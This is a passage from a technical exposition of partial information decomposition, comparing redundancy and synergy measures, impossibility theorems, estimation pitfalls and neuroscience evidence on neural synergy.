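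Makkeh, Gutknecht and Wibral (2020), in *Introducing a differentiable measure of pointwise shared information*, ask what someone could learn from a statement that either source alone would be enough to confirm. If the sources have the values $x_1$ and $x_2$, that statement is "$X_1 = x_1$ or $X_2 = x_2$". The shared information is how much it changes the surprisal of the outcome:

$$r_{\text{SX}} = \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid X_1{=}x_1 \text{ or } X_2{=}x_2)}{p(y)}.$$

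SX stands for "shared exclusion", because the statement excludes exactly the possibilities that both sources exclude. The table shows both pointwise measures for the AND gate, whose four input combinations are equally likely.

| $X_1, X_2, Y$ | $\Delta_1$ | $\Delta_2$ | $\Delta_{12}$ | $c$ | Counted by CCS | SX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.415 |
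| 0, 1, 0 | 0.415 | −0.585 | 0.415 | −0.585 | 0 | −0.170 |
| 1, 0, 0 | −0.585 | 0.415 | 0.415 | −0.585 | 0 | −0.170 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.415 |
| Average | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | −0.189 | 0.104 | 0.123 |

Under CCS, the inputs are redundant only when both are 0, because either one alone then determines the output. When both are 1, each provides 1 bit and the pair provides 2, so their information doesn't overlap.

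CCS and SX both violate monotonicity and allow negative atoms. CCS is also discontinuous because a tiny change in the probabilities can flip a sign and switch a term on or off, which makes it awkward to use with noisy data. SX is differentiable, and Makkeh and colleagues suggest using it to train neural networks.

### Starting from synergy

Synergistic disclosure, which Rosas and colleagues developed from work on data privacy, is the measure that Riedl and Rosas applied to the AND gate. It defines synergy directly, as the most that a message $V$ about the sources, possibly with some randomness, can reveal about the target while revealing nothing about either source alone:

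$$S_{\text{disc}} = \max_V I(V;Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(V;X_1) = I(V;X_2) = 0.$$

The result for the AND gate was 0.311 bits. For XOR, a message stating whether the two flips agree reveals the target, so the synergy is 1 bit.

The definition has a clear meaning, but its privacy condition is strict. In the example with three outcomes, a message that reveals nothing about whether $Y = 1$ or whether $Y = 2$ can reveal nothing about $Y$, so the synergy is zero. The full decomposition uses a different lattice from Williams and Beer's, but the number of atoms still grows super-exponentially with the number of sources. Rosas and colleagues therefore proposed a summary that merges many of the atoms.

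### The same cases under every measure

Each cell below gives, in order, the redundancy, the unique information of each source, and the synergy, all in bits. "Sum" is the total of two fair coin flips. For the disclosure measure, the table gives only the synergy.

| Measure | XOR | AND | Sum | Two-bit copy | Three outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $I_{\min}$ | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0.311 / 0 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 / 1 | 0.585 / 0.333 / 0.333 |
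| MMI | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0.311 / 0 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 / 1 | 0.918 / 0 / 0.667 |
| BROJA | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0.311 / 0 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 / 0 | 0.252 / 0.667 / 0 |
| CCS | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0.104 / 0.208 / 0.292 | 0 / 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 / 1 / 0 | 0.390 / 0.528 / 0.138 |
| SX | −0.585 / 0.585 / 0.415 | 0.123 / 0.189 / 0.311 | −0.085 / 0.585 / 0.415 | 0.415 / 0.585 / 0.415 | 0.390 / 0.528 / 0.138 |
| Disclosure | 1 | 0.311 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

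In the three-outcome example, BROJA and MMI give values at opposite ends of the range that the equations allow, and $I_{\min}$ gives a value in the middle.

The measures agree completely only when both sources are copies of a one-bit target, where they all give zero synergy. All except SX agree on XOR. Their synergy values range from 0.292 to 0.5 bits for the AND gate and from 0 to 1 bit for the two-bit copy.

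### What the two-bit copy should contain

Harder and colleagues drew a general rule from the two-bit copy in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012). Their identity property states that when the target is a copy of both sources, redundancy must equal the mutual information between the sources:

$$R\big(X_1, X_2;\,(X_1,X_2)\big) = I(X_1;X_2).$$

Under the identity property, independent sources have no redundancy about their copy. BROJA satisfies this property, but $I_{\min}$, MMI and SX don't. Ince thinks the property is too strong when the sources are correlated, because mutual information itself averages over positive and negative terms. CCS satisfies only a weaker version, which requires zero redundancy when the sources are independent.

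The target can be seen as two separate bits, which makes the identity property seem obvious, or as one variable with four equally likely values, which we could rename A, B, C and D. Liardi and colleagues point out that every measure they reviewed gives the same answer after such a renaming, and that nothing in the probabilities then marks A as "0 and 0". If both flips are 0, each source rules out D, the outcome in which both are 1. The 0.415 bits of redundancy under SX come from this shared exclusion.

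Disclosure gives 1 bit of synergy for a related reason. The target shows whether the two flips agree, but neither source alone does. We could describe the target's two bits as the first flip and whether the second flip matches it. The second of these bits is available only from both sources together.

The disagreement is partly about where redundancy comes from. Source redundancy exists because the sources are correlated, as when two neurons respond to the same word. Mechanistic redundancy comes from how the target depends on the sources, and it can exist even when the sources are independent. For example, if the two inputs to an AND gate are independent, a 0 on either one still shows that the output is 0.

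These ideas are hard to combine. If a measure satisfies the identity property and never gives less redundancy when the target becomes more detailed, then independent sources have zero redundancy about a target that copies them, and therefore about anything computed from them, including their AND. BROJA avoids this result by violating the second condition. It gives zero redundancy about the pair of inputs but 0.311 bits about their AND, even though the pair determines the AND. Rauh and colleagues proved in *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) that the identity property also conflicts with non-negative atoms when there are three or more sources.

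In a neural network, the researcher usually knows which part of a composite target belongs to which unit. If two units never affect each other and each predicts only its own later activity, calling their information synergistic would be misleading. This favours a measure that assigns zero synergy to the independent two-bit copy.

### What a negative atom could mean

SX gives XOR a redundancy of −0.585 bits. Suppose both flips are 1, so that $Y = 0$. The statement "the first flip is 1 or the second flip is 1" rules out only the case where both are 0. Of the three cases left, only one has $Y = 0$, so the probability that $Y = 0$ drops from 1/2 to 1/3, and $\log_2 \tfrac{2}{3} = -0.585$.

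Makkeh and colleagues call this misinformation, because someone who had only the shared information would be more likely to predict the wrong value than someone with none. They also split each atom into an informative part and a misinformative part, neither of which can be negative. In the XOR example, the redundancy is an informative part of 0.415 bits minus a misinformative part of 1 bit.

Individual terms in ordinary mutual information can also be negative, but their average never is. Average pointwise redundancy isn't guaranteed to be nonnegative, because each case uses a different "or" statement, so the average isn't the mutual information between any fixed pair of variables.

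When some atoms are negative, the atoms can't be read as shares of a total. In the XOR example, SX assigns each source 0.585 bits of unique information, although neither alone carries any information about the target. The unique information cancels the negative redundancy. The two unique atoms add up to 117% of the total, so reporting that "41.5% of the information is synergistic" would make little sense. SX also assigns the sum of two coin flips 0.415 bits of synergy, below the half-bit minimum that holds whenever redundancy can't be negative.

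Ince sees negative atoms as a possible sign of mechanistic redundancy, while Kolchinsky attributes them to the framework. Kolchinsky argues that the usual rule linking the overlap of two sets to their union needn't hold for information, and defines redundancy and synergy separately. The drawback is that the parts no longer add up to the total information.

### How the measures group, and how to choose

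Liardi and colleagues checked 19 measures against about 20 proposed properties and grouped them by the properties they satisfy. The measures divide most clearly by whether they allow redundancy to be negative. CCS, SX and an earlier pointwise measure by Finn and Lizier do, and they form a group far from the rest. Among the others, two measures stand apart because they violate monotonicity. Three more define redundancy through a variable that both sources could supply. These obey monotonicity, but atoms other than redundancy can be negative.

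All but one of the remaining measures have no negative atoms when there are two sources. $I_{\min}$ and MMI belong to a small subgroup of measures that have no negative atoms for any number of sources but fail the identity property. BROJA belongs to another subgroup, whose measures satisfy the identity property but handle only two sources. About a quarter of the properties is enough to reproduce the main groups.

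BROJA satisfies the most properties (16) and CCS the fewest (5). Some of the properties are disputed and others overlap, so these counts don't rank the measures by quality. The review also doesn't test how the measures behave on real data.

Its advice is to start with the question a researcher wants to answer:

- If independent sources should show no redundancy about their joint future, the measure must give zero for the independent two-bit copy. This rules out $I_{\min}$, MMI and SX.
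- If the atoms are supposed to be amounts of information that someone could transmit or use, they must not be negative. If they describe how individual observations change beliefs, negative values are acceptable.
- If the data are noisy or limited, the measure should be continuous, so that small errors in the probabilities cause only small errors in the atoms.
- If the analysis combines several scales or subsystems, the measure should be additive, meaning that the redundancies of unrelated systems add up.
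- The measure must also be defined for the data. Some work only for discrete variables, some only for Gaussian ones and some only for two sources.

The measures differ on additivity, which requires the amounts for two unrelated systems to sum to the amounts for the combined system. If $X_1$ determines $Y_1$ in one system and $X_2$ determines $Y_2$ in an unrelated one, neither system contains redundancy, because each has only one informative source. When the two are treated as a single system, MMI gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, while BROJA gives zero for both.

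### Which conclusions survive a change of measure

The difference between synergy and redundancy does not depend on the choice of redundancy function, because the two-source equations fix it. If synergy exceeds redundancy by 0.2 bits for one pair of attention heads and by 0.1 bits for another, changing the function will not alter either number.

No measure that obeys Williams and Beer's rules can give more synergy than MMI, so a finding of little synergy under MMI is also robust, while a finding of substantial synergy is much weaker evidence. With discrete data and two sources, a researcher can calculate both BROJA and MMI. Any continuous measure with non-negative atoms that obeys Williams and Beer's rules and shares BROJA's assumption must give a synergy value between theirs. Both give 0.5 bits for the AND gate, but they differ by one bit for the two-bit copy. CCS and SX don't share BROJA's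 assumption and can fall outside the range, as they do for the AND gate.

Changing the measure can reverse which of two systems has more raw synergy. Under MMI, the two-bit copy has twice as much synergy as the AND gate, but under BROJA the copy has none and the AND gate has half a bit. A claim that one layer is more synergistic than another could therefore depend on the measure, especially if units in one layer mostly predict their own later activity and units in the other combine their inputs.

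This matters for one of the tests of emergence that Riedl and Rosas recommend, which measures synergy in the information two parts carry about their joint future. If two independent units each keep the same value forever, their joint future is a two-bit copy of their present. The units never interact, yet the test gives 1 bit of synergy under MMI. It gives zero under BROJA or CCS. Riedl used MMI for this test in experiments on groups of AI agents, but also repeated the analysis with a second redundancy measure and corrected for each agent's tendency to repeat itself. The study that found a synergistic core in language models also used MMI, within an extension of the PID that decomposes the target as well as the sources. Using another measure could change how much synergy the study found and which heads ranked highest.

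Some findings of synergy depend much less on the choice of measure. One example is the request that is dangerous only because it mentions both a particular chemical and an enclosed space. If the feature for each were active in half of all requests, independently of the other, danger would be the output of an AND gate, for which every measure in the table gives some synergy, from 0.292 to 0.5 bits of the 0.811 available.

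## What prevents an exact measurement of synergy in a large network?

Splitting the information from two sources is simple once a researcher has chosen a redundancy function, but a layer of a large model has thousands of units. With many sources, reasonable requirements for a decomposition contradict each other, there are too many atoms to compute, and the probabilities become very hard to estimate. Researchers therefore use summaries that are easier to compute but can miss synergy or indicate it where there is none.

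### Three 1-bit atoms in 2 bits of information

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent fair coin flips, let $X_3 = X_1 \oplus X_2$, and let the target $Y$ be the triple $(X_1, X_2, X_3)$. Any two of these variables determine the third, so $Y$ has four equally likely values and the sources together give 2 bits about it.

Each source alone gives 1 bit about $Y$. Any two of the sources are independent, and $Y$ is a relabelling of that pair, so by the identity property the two have no redundant information about $Y$. But $X_2$ and $X_3$ together determine $X_1$, so the bit that $X_1$ carries belongs to the atom for information available either from $X_1$ or from $X_2$ and $X_3$ together. The same reasoning applies to the other two sources, which gives three atoms of 1 bit each, or 3 bits in total, although the sources only have 2.

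In *Reconsidering unique information*, Rauh and colleagues used this case to prove that the identity property conflicts with non-negative atoms. The equations balance only if some other atom is −1 bit or lower. In the proof, that atom represents information that any two sources provide but no single source does.

One solution is to give up the identity property. MMI lacks this property, and assigns 1 bit to information that all three sources share and 1 bit to information that any two provide. The total is correct, but it is odd for three sources to share a full bit when any two of them are independent.

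### When the order of the target matters

Rejecting the identity property doesn't remove every conflict. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, consider three requirements that ordinary mutual information satisfies:

- Non-negativity: no atom is below zero.
- Invariance under re-encoding: renaming a variable's values leaves the atoms unchanged.
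- The target chain rule: if the target has two parts, redundancy about the whole equals redundancy about the first part plus redundancy about the second once we know the first.

The chain rule is $R(A,B) = R(A) + R(B|A)$, where $R(A)$ is the sources' redundancy about $A$. To get $R(B|A)$, we calculate the redundancy about $B$ separately for each value of $A$ and average the results.

Matthias and colleagues prove that no decomposition can satisfy all three requirements, even with two sources. In one example, the sources are two independent coin flips, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and the target has two parts, $A = X_1$ and $B = X_1 \oplus X_2$.

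- Starting with $A$: $X_2$ carries no information about $A$, so there is no redundancy. Once we know $A$, $X_1$ has nothing to add about $B$, so there is again no redundancy. The total is 0 bits.
- Starting with $B$: neither flip alone carries information about $B$, so there is no redundancy. Once we know $B$, either flip determines $A$, which gives 1 bit of redundancy. The total is 1 bit.

The two calculations concern the same target with its parts in a different order. Invariance under re-encoding requires them to agree.

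Allowing negative atoms isn't enough to avoid the impossibility result, because the proof needs only two weak consequences of non-negativity. The first is that a source with no information about the target has zero redundancy with any other source. The second is that two sources that each determine the target share all the information about it. SX satisfies the chain rule and invariance by violating the first condition, which is why its redundancy for XOR is −0.585 bits.

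Any two of the three requirements are compatible. Matthias and colleagues show this for non-negativity and the chain rule by constructing a decomposition that depends on the order of the target's parts. For the target above, one order gives 1 bit of unique information from each source and no synergy, while the other gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy.

They consider invariance the least negotiable requirement. Someone's uncertainty about tomorrow's temperature shouldn't depend on whether the forecast is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. They would give up the chain rule for a measure with a convincing practical interpretation, such as BROJA. They would also accept a measure with negative atoms if those atoms can be explained, for example as misinformation.

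For work on neural networks, the chain rule is probably the easiest to give up, but without it a researcher can't calculate the synergy about a long activation vector by working through its components and adding up the results. MMI and BROJA both have this limitation. The theorem doesn't rule out measures that apply only to restricted kinds of data, such as continuous variables.

### Is the lattice at fault?

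In *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026) draw a more radical conclusion from the three-source case, arguing that the lattice itself is inadequate, so no choice of requirements can repair it. An atom's position in the lattice records which groups of sources can supply a piece of information, but not how that piece depends on the other pieces.

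The longer paper, *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, 2026), compares two systems. The first is the three-source case above, where the total information is 2 bits. The second has three unrelated XOR triples, and each source holds one bit from every triple. The target takes one bit from each triple, each from a different source. These three bits are independent, so the total information is 3 bits. Under the identity property and Williams and Beer's rules for redundancy, both systems have the same three 1-bit atoms, so no formula could recover the total from the atoms.

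*Structural Impossibility* reaches the same result without a redundancy function. It considers systems in which each group of sources either determines a given target bit or carries no information about it. It assigns the bit's full entropy to the atom for the groups that determine the bit.

Lyu and colleagues propose leaving one of the three linked atoms out of the sum when the target is made of all three sources. This omission gives the correct 2 bits, but they have no equivalent rule for four or more variables.

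Matthias and colleagues reply that the atoms mean what their names suggest only if they add up. Whatever $X_1$ reveals about the target is either also available from $X_2$ or it isn't, so the redundant and unique parts must add up to everything $X_1$ reveals. If they don't, at least one of them is mislabeled.

This reply is persuasive. The construction in *Structural Impossibility* counts every target bit in full even when the bits depend on each other, so it builds in the overcounting. It shows that knowing which sources can recover each bit isn't enough to determine the total, but it doesn't rule out measures like MMI, whose atoms add up to 2 bits in the three-source case.

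Lyu and colleagues also propose measuring synergy without a lattice. They replace the sources with modified versions $X'_1, \dots, X'_n$, which keep each source's own relation to the target but are otherwise independent of each other. The total synergy is then

$$H(Y|X'_1,\dots,X'_n) - H(Y|X_1,\dots,X_n).$$

For XOR this gives 1 bit, as it should, but the result can be negative. For example, if two sources are the same noisy reading of the target, the modified versions act like two separate readings and give more information about the target than the real sources do. In Lyu and colleagues' simulations of a magnet, synergy between neighbouring sites became negative near the temperature at which the magnet loses its order.

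### The number of atoms

Even if everyone agreed on a definition, a full decomposition would be practical only for a handful of units. The number of atoms is two less than the corresponding Dedekind number, and Dedekind numbers grow extremely fast as units are added.

| Sources | Equations from mutual information | Atoms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 18 |
| 4 | 15 | 166 |
| 5 | 31 | 7,579 |
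| 6 | 63 | 7,828,352 |

A decomposition with eight sources has more than $10^{22}$ atoms. In *Translating Measures onto Mechanisms*, a review of these methods for neuroscientists, Rebbin, Down and colleagues (2025) put the practical limit at about eight variables, even with high-performance computing. They also question whether a complete decomposition would be useful, since nobody could interpret so many numbers.

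The gap between the last two columns is the number of missing equations the redundancy function must supply. This number rises from one with two sources to 7,548 with five, so with five sources nearly all of the result depends on the chosen definition of redundancy.

### Estimating the probabilities

So far, the calculations have assumed that we know the exact probabilities. In practice, researchers have a finite sample of activations, and chance patterns in the sample look like information. If $X$ and $Y$ are independent, their mutual information calculated from observed frequencies is too high on average by about

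$$\frac{(K_X-1)(K_Y-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits},$$

where $K_X$ and $K_Y$ are the numbers of possible values and $N$ is the number of independent samples. Two sources with $K$ values each have $K^2$ joint values, so the error is much larger for the pair than for either source. When neither source has anything to do with the target, the estimate of $S - R$ is therefore too high by about

$$\frac{(K-1)^2(K_Y-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits}.$$

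With eight values per variable and 5,000 samples, this comes to 0.05 bits of apparent synergy. Rebbin and colleagues also warn that too little data can produce spurious synergy. In a language model, tokens from the same text aren't independent, which makes the problem worse than it would be with the same number of independent samples.

Subtracting the expected error helps if the sample is large enough. Researchers can also build a null model by shuffling the target across samples, which removes its relationship to the sources and shows how much synergy appears by chance. A result above that level shows only that the sources carry some information about the target.

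A stricter null model shuffles one source among samples with the same target value. This preserves each source's own relation to the target and breaks any additional link between the sources. But the shuffled data will usually still contain synergy under MMI, because a second noisy reading of the target adds information to the first. The comparison therefore tests whether that additional link matters, not whether synergy is present. Repeating the analysis on a network with random weights tests whether training produced the effect.

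Activations are continuous, so researchers often discretise them into bins, and the choice of bins can create synergy. Let $A$ and $B$ be independent fair coin flips. Suppose one unit has the value $2A + B$, another has the value $A \oplus B$, and the target is $B$. With four bins, one for each value, the first unit determines $B$ by itself and there is no synergy. With two bins, one for 0 and 1 and one for 2 and 3, the first unit reveals only $A$. Neither unit alone then carries any information about $B$, but together they determine it, so the whole bit is synergistic.

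Making the bins finer doesn't solve the problem. In *Shannon invariants*, Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025) point out that a deterministic network with continuous activations can in theory give every input a distinct activation pattern. If even single neurons take a distinct value for every input, each neuron identifies the input and therefore the target, so all the information is redundant. Binned estimates then mostly reflect how the activations cluster.

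One remedy is to add noise to the activations, and another is to restrict them to a few levels during both training and evaluation. Gutknecht and colleagues use eight levels and treat the training set as the entire population, so they can calculate the probabilities directly. Their results are exact, but apply only to a specially built network and its training data.

Another shortcut is to assume that all the variables are jointly Gaussian, so that correlations determine every mutual information. For two variables with correlation $\rho$, the mutual information is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-\rho^2)$ bits. This takes far less data than counting joint states, but it can't detect XOR. Two independent fair coin flips and their XOR have no correlation in any pair, so a Gaussian estimate gives 0 bits of synergy instead of 1.

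A Gaussian estimate does detect the synergy in the earlier example, where one unit records the noise in another and a single direction in activation space recovers the signal. Such a direction always exists when the target is a single variable and the Gaussian assumption holds, because some weighted sum of the sources carries all their information about the target. A linear probe could compute that sum. Gaussian methods are therefore good at finding synergy that a change of basis would remove, but they miss the XOR-like kind that causes more trouble for single-feature analysis.

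Gaussian estimates also fail when the activations have more dimensions than there are samples, as in Marks's main dataset of true and false statements. Some weighted sum of the activations can then almost always match any set of labels exactly, so the estimated information would be infinite.

### Looking only at pairs or triples

The most common compromise is to measure synergy for many small groups and average the results. To see what this can miss, let the target be the XOR of three independent fair flips:

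$$Y = X_1 \oplus X_2 \oplus X_3.$$

If we know $X_1$ and $X_2$ but not $X_3$, $Y$ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Therefore

$$I(X_1;Y) = I(X_2;Y) = I(X_1,X_2;Y) = 0,$$

and any decomposition with non-negative atoms gives this pair zero synergy. The same is true of the other two pairs, so the pairwise average is zero. All three flips together give 1 bit, and that bit is entirely synergistic.

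Measuring triples of features would reveal an XOR of three coin flips but miss an XOR of four. It would also take a lot of computation, since a dictionary of 16,384 features contains about 733 billion triples.

Adding up pairwise synergies can also count the same information more than once. Suppose the target is $X_1 \oplus X_2$ and the network contains ten copies of $X_2$. Each copy has 1 bit of synergy with $X_1$, so the pairwise total is 10 bits, although the target's entropy is only 1 bit.

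*Reconsidering unique information* suggests another option for measures that handle only two sources, which is to combine several units into one source. In the three-way XOR, treating $X_2$ and $X_3$ as a single source gives 1 bit of synergy between that source and $X_1$. But it is hard to know which units to combine. There are more than $10^{29}$ ways to divide 100 units into two groups, and if all the inputs to an XOR end up in the same group, the synergy between the groups is zero.

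### O-information

O-information describes a whole set of variables with one number. It is the difference between two measures of how strongly the variables depend on each other:

$$\Omega = \mathrm{TC} - \mathrm{DTC}.$$

The first, total correlation, compares the separate entropies with the joint entropy:

$$\mathrm{TC} = \sum_i H(X_i) - H(X_1,\dots,X_n).$$

The second, dual total correlation, removes from the joint entropy whatever uncertainty about each variable remains once we know all the others:

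$$\mathrm{DTC} = H(X_1,\dots,X_n) - \sum_i H(X_i|X_{-i}),$$

where $X_{-i}$ means every variable except $X_i$.

Two fair coin flips and their XOR have 1 bit of entropy each and 2 bits jointly, so $\mathrm{TC} = 3 - 2 = 1$. Any two of them determine the third, so $\mathrm{DTC} = 2 - 0 = 2$ and $\Omega = -1$. For three copies of one flip, $\mathrm{TC} = 3 - 1 = 2$, $\mathrm{DTC} = 1$ and $\Omega = +1$. A negative $\Omega$ means that synergy dominates, and a positive $\Omega$ means that redundancy does.

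With three variables, O-information equals $R - S$ whichever variable we call the target, but the individual atoms depend on that choice. Rebbin and colleagues show that for the AND gate, MMI and BROJA both give 0.5 bits of synergy when the output is the target but only 0.189 bits when one of the inputs is. The difference $R - S$ is −0.189 bits in both cases.

Synergy and redundancy can cancel in O-information, as they can in the two-source balance. An XOR triple alongside an unrelated set of three copies gives $\Omega = 0$. Redundancy also counts for more when it involves more variables. A bit copied across seven units contributes +5, enough to cancel five separate XOR triples. Rebbin and colleagues suggest also reporting $\mathrm{TC} + \mathrm{DTC}$, which measures the overall strength of dependence. This sum is 3 for both the XOR triple and the three copies. Together, the two numbers distinguish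 weak dependence from strong dependence in which synergy and redundancy cancel, but they don't measure synergy and redundancy separately.

O-information requires only about $2n$ entropies for $n$ variables, so it can be computed for hundreds of variables. But it doesn't reduce the amount of data needed, because half of those entropies involve nearly all the variables at once. For large systems, researchers typically use Gaussian estimates, which give an XOR triple a score of 0 instead of −1.

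### Shannon invariants

Gutknecht and colleagues look for averages over the atoms that are the same under every redundancy function, and call them Shannon invariants. One is the average degree of redundancy:

$$\bar r = \frac{\sum_i I(X_i;Y)}{I(X_1,\dots,X_n;Y)}.$$

An atom's degree of redundancy is the number of single sources that provide it. The sum in the numerator counts each atom once for every such source, so dividing by the total information gives the average. The other invariant is the average degree of vulnerability:

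$$\bar v = \frac{\sum_i I(X_i;Y|X_{-i})}{I(X_1,\dots,X_n;Y)}.$$

Each term in the numerator is the information one source adds when we already have all the others. An atom's degree of vulnerability is the number of sources that are indispensable to it.

| Sources and target | $\bar r$ | $\bar v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the target | 2 | 0 |
| XOR of two flips | 0 | 2 |
| XOR of three flips | 0 | 3 |
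| Two flips and their XOR, with all three as the target | 1.5 | 0 |
| Three sources, any two of which determine the target | 0 | 0 |

For an example of the last row, let $Y$ and $K$ be independent random digits from 0 to 2. The sources are the remainders of $K$, $K + Y$ and $K + 2Y$ after division by 3. No source alone carries any information about $Y$, but any two determine it. Labelling the sources one at a time would miss this information, and so would removing a single source and checking what disappears.

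If no atom is negative, a value of $\bar r$ below 1 proves that some information is synergistic, but synergy can also be present when $\bar r$ is above 1. Suppose the target consists of one bit that ten units copy and one bit that is the XOR of two other units. Half of the information is synergistic, but $\bar r = 10/2 = 5$. We also can't tell from the invariants which units are responsible for the synergy.

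Like O-information, they avoid the explosion in the number of atoms but still require the information in all the sources together. In one of Gutknecht and colleagues' experiments, a network learned to compress images of faces into 128 units and reconstruct them. Vulnerability was zero in every layer, to within numerical error. The size of the dataset may explain this better than the way the network works. The 128 units, with eight levels each, have far more joint states than there are images, so each image can have its own pattern even when one unit is missing.

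### Decomposing a system's future

Integrated information decomposition (ΦID) extends PID to systems that change over time, such as two brain regions. PID treats the target as a whole, whereas ΦID also describes how the parts' future states share the information. For two parts, the information in their past states can be redundant, unique to the first part, unique to the second, or synergistic. The same four types apply to their future states, which gives 16 combinations, called atoms.

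Two of these atoms matter most here. "Redundancy that persists" is information that each part carries both now and later, as when two units hold copies of a bit that never changes. "Synergy that persists" is information available only from both parts together, both now and later. For example, two units could take new random values at every step but keep the same XOR. Neither unit's value alone would predict anything about the next step, but their present XOR would predict their next XOR.

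Ordinary mutual information gives nine equations for the 16 atoms. Applying a redundancy function in both directions, from past to future and from future to past, adds six. The last equation comes from a rule for redundancy that persists. Under MMI, that redundancy is usually the smallest of the four mutual informations between one part's past and one part's future.

These choices can produce strange results even in simple systems. Take the earlier pair of independent units that never change, each holding one random bit. The natural answer is 1 bit of unique information that persists in each part. With MMI throughout, the equations give the following atoms instead:

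| Past type | Future: redundant | Unique to part 1 | Unique to part 2 | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unique to part 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unique to part 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Synergistic | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

With MMI, persistent synergy is 2 bits, equal to all the information in the system, even though the parts are independent. A redundancy function that assigns zero redundancy to the independent two-bit copy leaves only the two unique atoms. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues combined ΦID with MMI, so their study of language models could be affected by this problem.

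ΦID also has no outside target, so it can show that two units jointly carry information about their own future, but not whether that information concerns a dangerous request or the position of a comma. The number of atoms is the square of the number in a PID, or 324 for three parts and 27,556 for four. Researchers therefore usually apply ΦID to pairs, and analyzing pairs can't detect an XOR of three units that persists while their individual values change at random.

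## What has neuroscience found about synergy in brains?

Neuroscientists measured synergy long before the partial information decomposition existed. They wanted to know whether the information each neuron carries about a stimulus, when recorded separately, adds up to all the information the neurons carry together. The answer varies across the nervous system. More recent studies use scans to compare whole brain regions and report that synergy dominates, but that result is probably due in part to how they measure it.

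### Spikes, pairs and populations

Neurons communicate through spikes, which are brief, nearly identical electrical pulses. In 1993, Timothy Gawne and Barry Richmond recorded spikes from pairs of neighbouring neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, while monkeys viewed images. Most of the information each neuron carried about the images was independent of the other's, with a modest overlap, even though neighbours receive similar inputs.

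A clear early case of synergy came from a single neuron. Brenner, Strong and colleagues (2000), in *Symbols and synergy in a neural code*, recorded H1, a motion-sensitive neuron in the blowfly's visual system, while showing the fly the same 10 seconds of horizontal motion 350 times. If the neuron fires at a rate $r(t)$ at time $t$, with an average rate of $\bar r$, then one spike carries on average

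$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \frac{r(t)}{\bar r}\,\log_2\frac{r(t)}{\bar r}\;dt\ \text{ bits}$$

about the stimulus, where $T$ is its length. A constant firing rate gives zero. The more sharply spikes cluster at particular moments, the more each one reveals.

In H1, a single spike carried 1.53 bits and the neuron fired 37 times a second, so independent spikes would have carried about 56 bits per second. The whole spike train carried 75 bits per second, so adding up the information in single spikes misses a quarter of the total.

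The same formula works for any event, such as two spikes a given interval apart. Two spikes very close together carried up to about 130% more information than two separate spikes. At intermediate intervals they carried 10–20% less, and beyond 30 to 40 milliseconds they were independent.

This is synergy between moments in one neuron's activity, not between neurons. It is also the net balance $S - R$ rather than the synergy atom of a PID. The method measures how much information a pattern carries but doesn't show what the information is about. *The information transmitted by spike patterns in single neurons* (2009) adds that studies that found positive synergy between time bins had not shown which spike patterns were responsible.

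Averaging over all firing patterns can also hide synergy. *Synergy from Silence in a Combinatorial Neural Code* measured the information in each firing pattern separately, for groups of retinal cells during naturalistic stimulation. Some patterns were synergistic and others redundant, but a synergistic pattern that occurs rarely has little effect on the average.

Other populations show almost no net synergy or redundancy. *Efficient population coding of naturalistic whisker motion in the ventro-posterior medial thalamus* reports that information about whisker movement grew roughly in proportion to the number of neurons recorded. The sum of the neurons' separate contributions was close to the total. Synergy and redundancy could both have been present and cancelled each other out.

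### How shared noise creates synergy

In 2003, Elad Schneidman, William Bialek and Michael Berry distinguished three things people meant when they called two neurons independent. The neurons' activity might be uncorrelated overall, it might be uncorrelated for any fixed stimulus, or their information might add up. An identity that Brenner and colleagues also use connects all three:

$$S - R = I(X_1;X_2|Y) - I(X_1;X_2),$$

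where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the neurons' responses and $Y$ is the stimulus. The first term is the dependence that remains when the stimulus is fixed, which comes from shared noise. The second is the total dependence. If the noise is independent, the first term is zero, so synergy can't exceed redundancy.

For example, suppose each neuron's response is the stimulus plus noise, where the stimulus and both noises are Gaussian with variance 1. Each neuron alone then provides 0.5 bits about the stimulus.

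| Correlation between the noises | Information from both (bits) | $S - R$ (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.61 | −0.39 |
| 0 | 0.79 | −0.21 |
| −0.5 | 1.16 | +0.16 |

When the noises are positively correlated, the neurons have the same errors and a second neuron adds little, whereas negatively correlated errors partly cancel. If one neuron responded in the opposite direction to the stimulus, the first and last rows would swap. This matches the general rule in *Clustering of Neural Activity* that information falls when noise correlations have the same sign as the correlations that the stimulus produces.

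A synergy value reveals little about the circuit that produced it. *Information theoretic measures of neural and behavioural coupling predict representational drift* (2026) applies the BROJA measure to pairs of neurons in mice moving through a maze. According to the paper, two neurons can show high synergy because they inhibit each other or because they respond differently to some other variable.

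### Does reading a synergistic code require knowing the correlations?

Peter Latham and Sheila Nirenberg argued in 2005 that whether a neural code is synergistic is a separate question from whether a brain area, or an experimenter, must know how the neurons are correlated to read it. They argued that the second question should be answered by measuring what a decoder loses when it ignores the correlations.

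In the last row of the table, the best estimate of the stimulus is proportional to $X_1 + X_2$. Someone who wrongly assumed the noises were independent would use the same sum and get only the scale wrong. So ignoring the correlation loses none of the information, even though there is net synergy.

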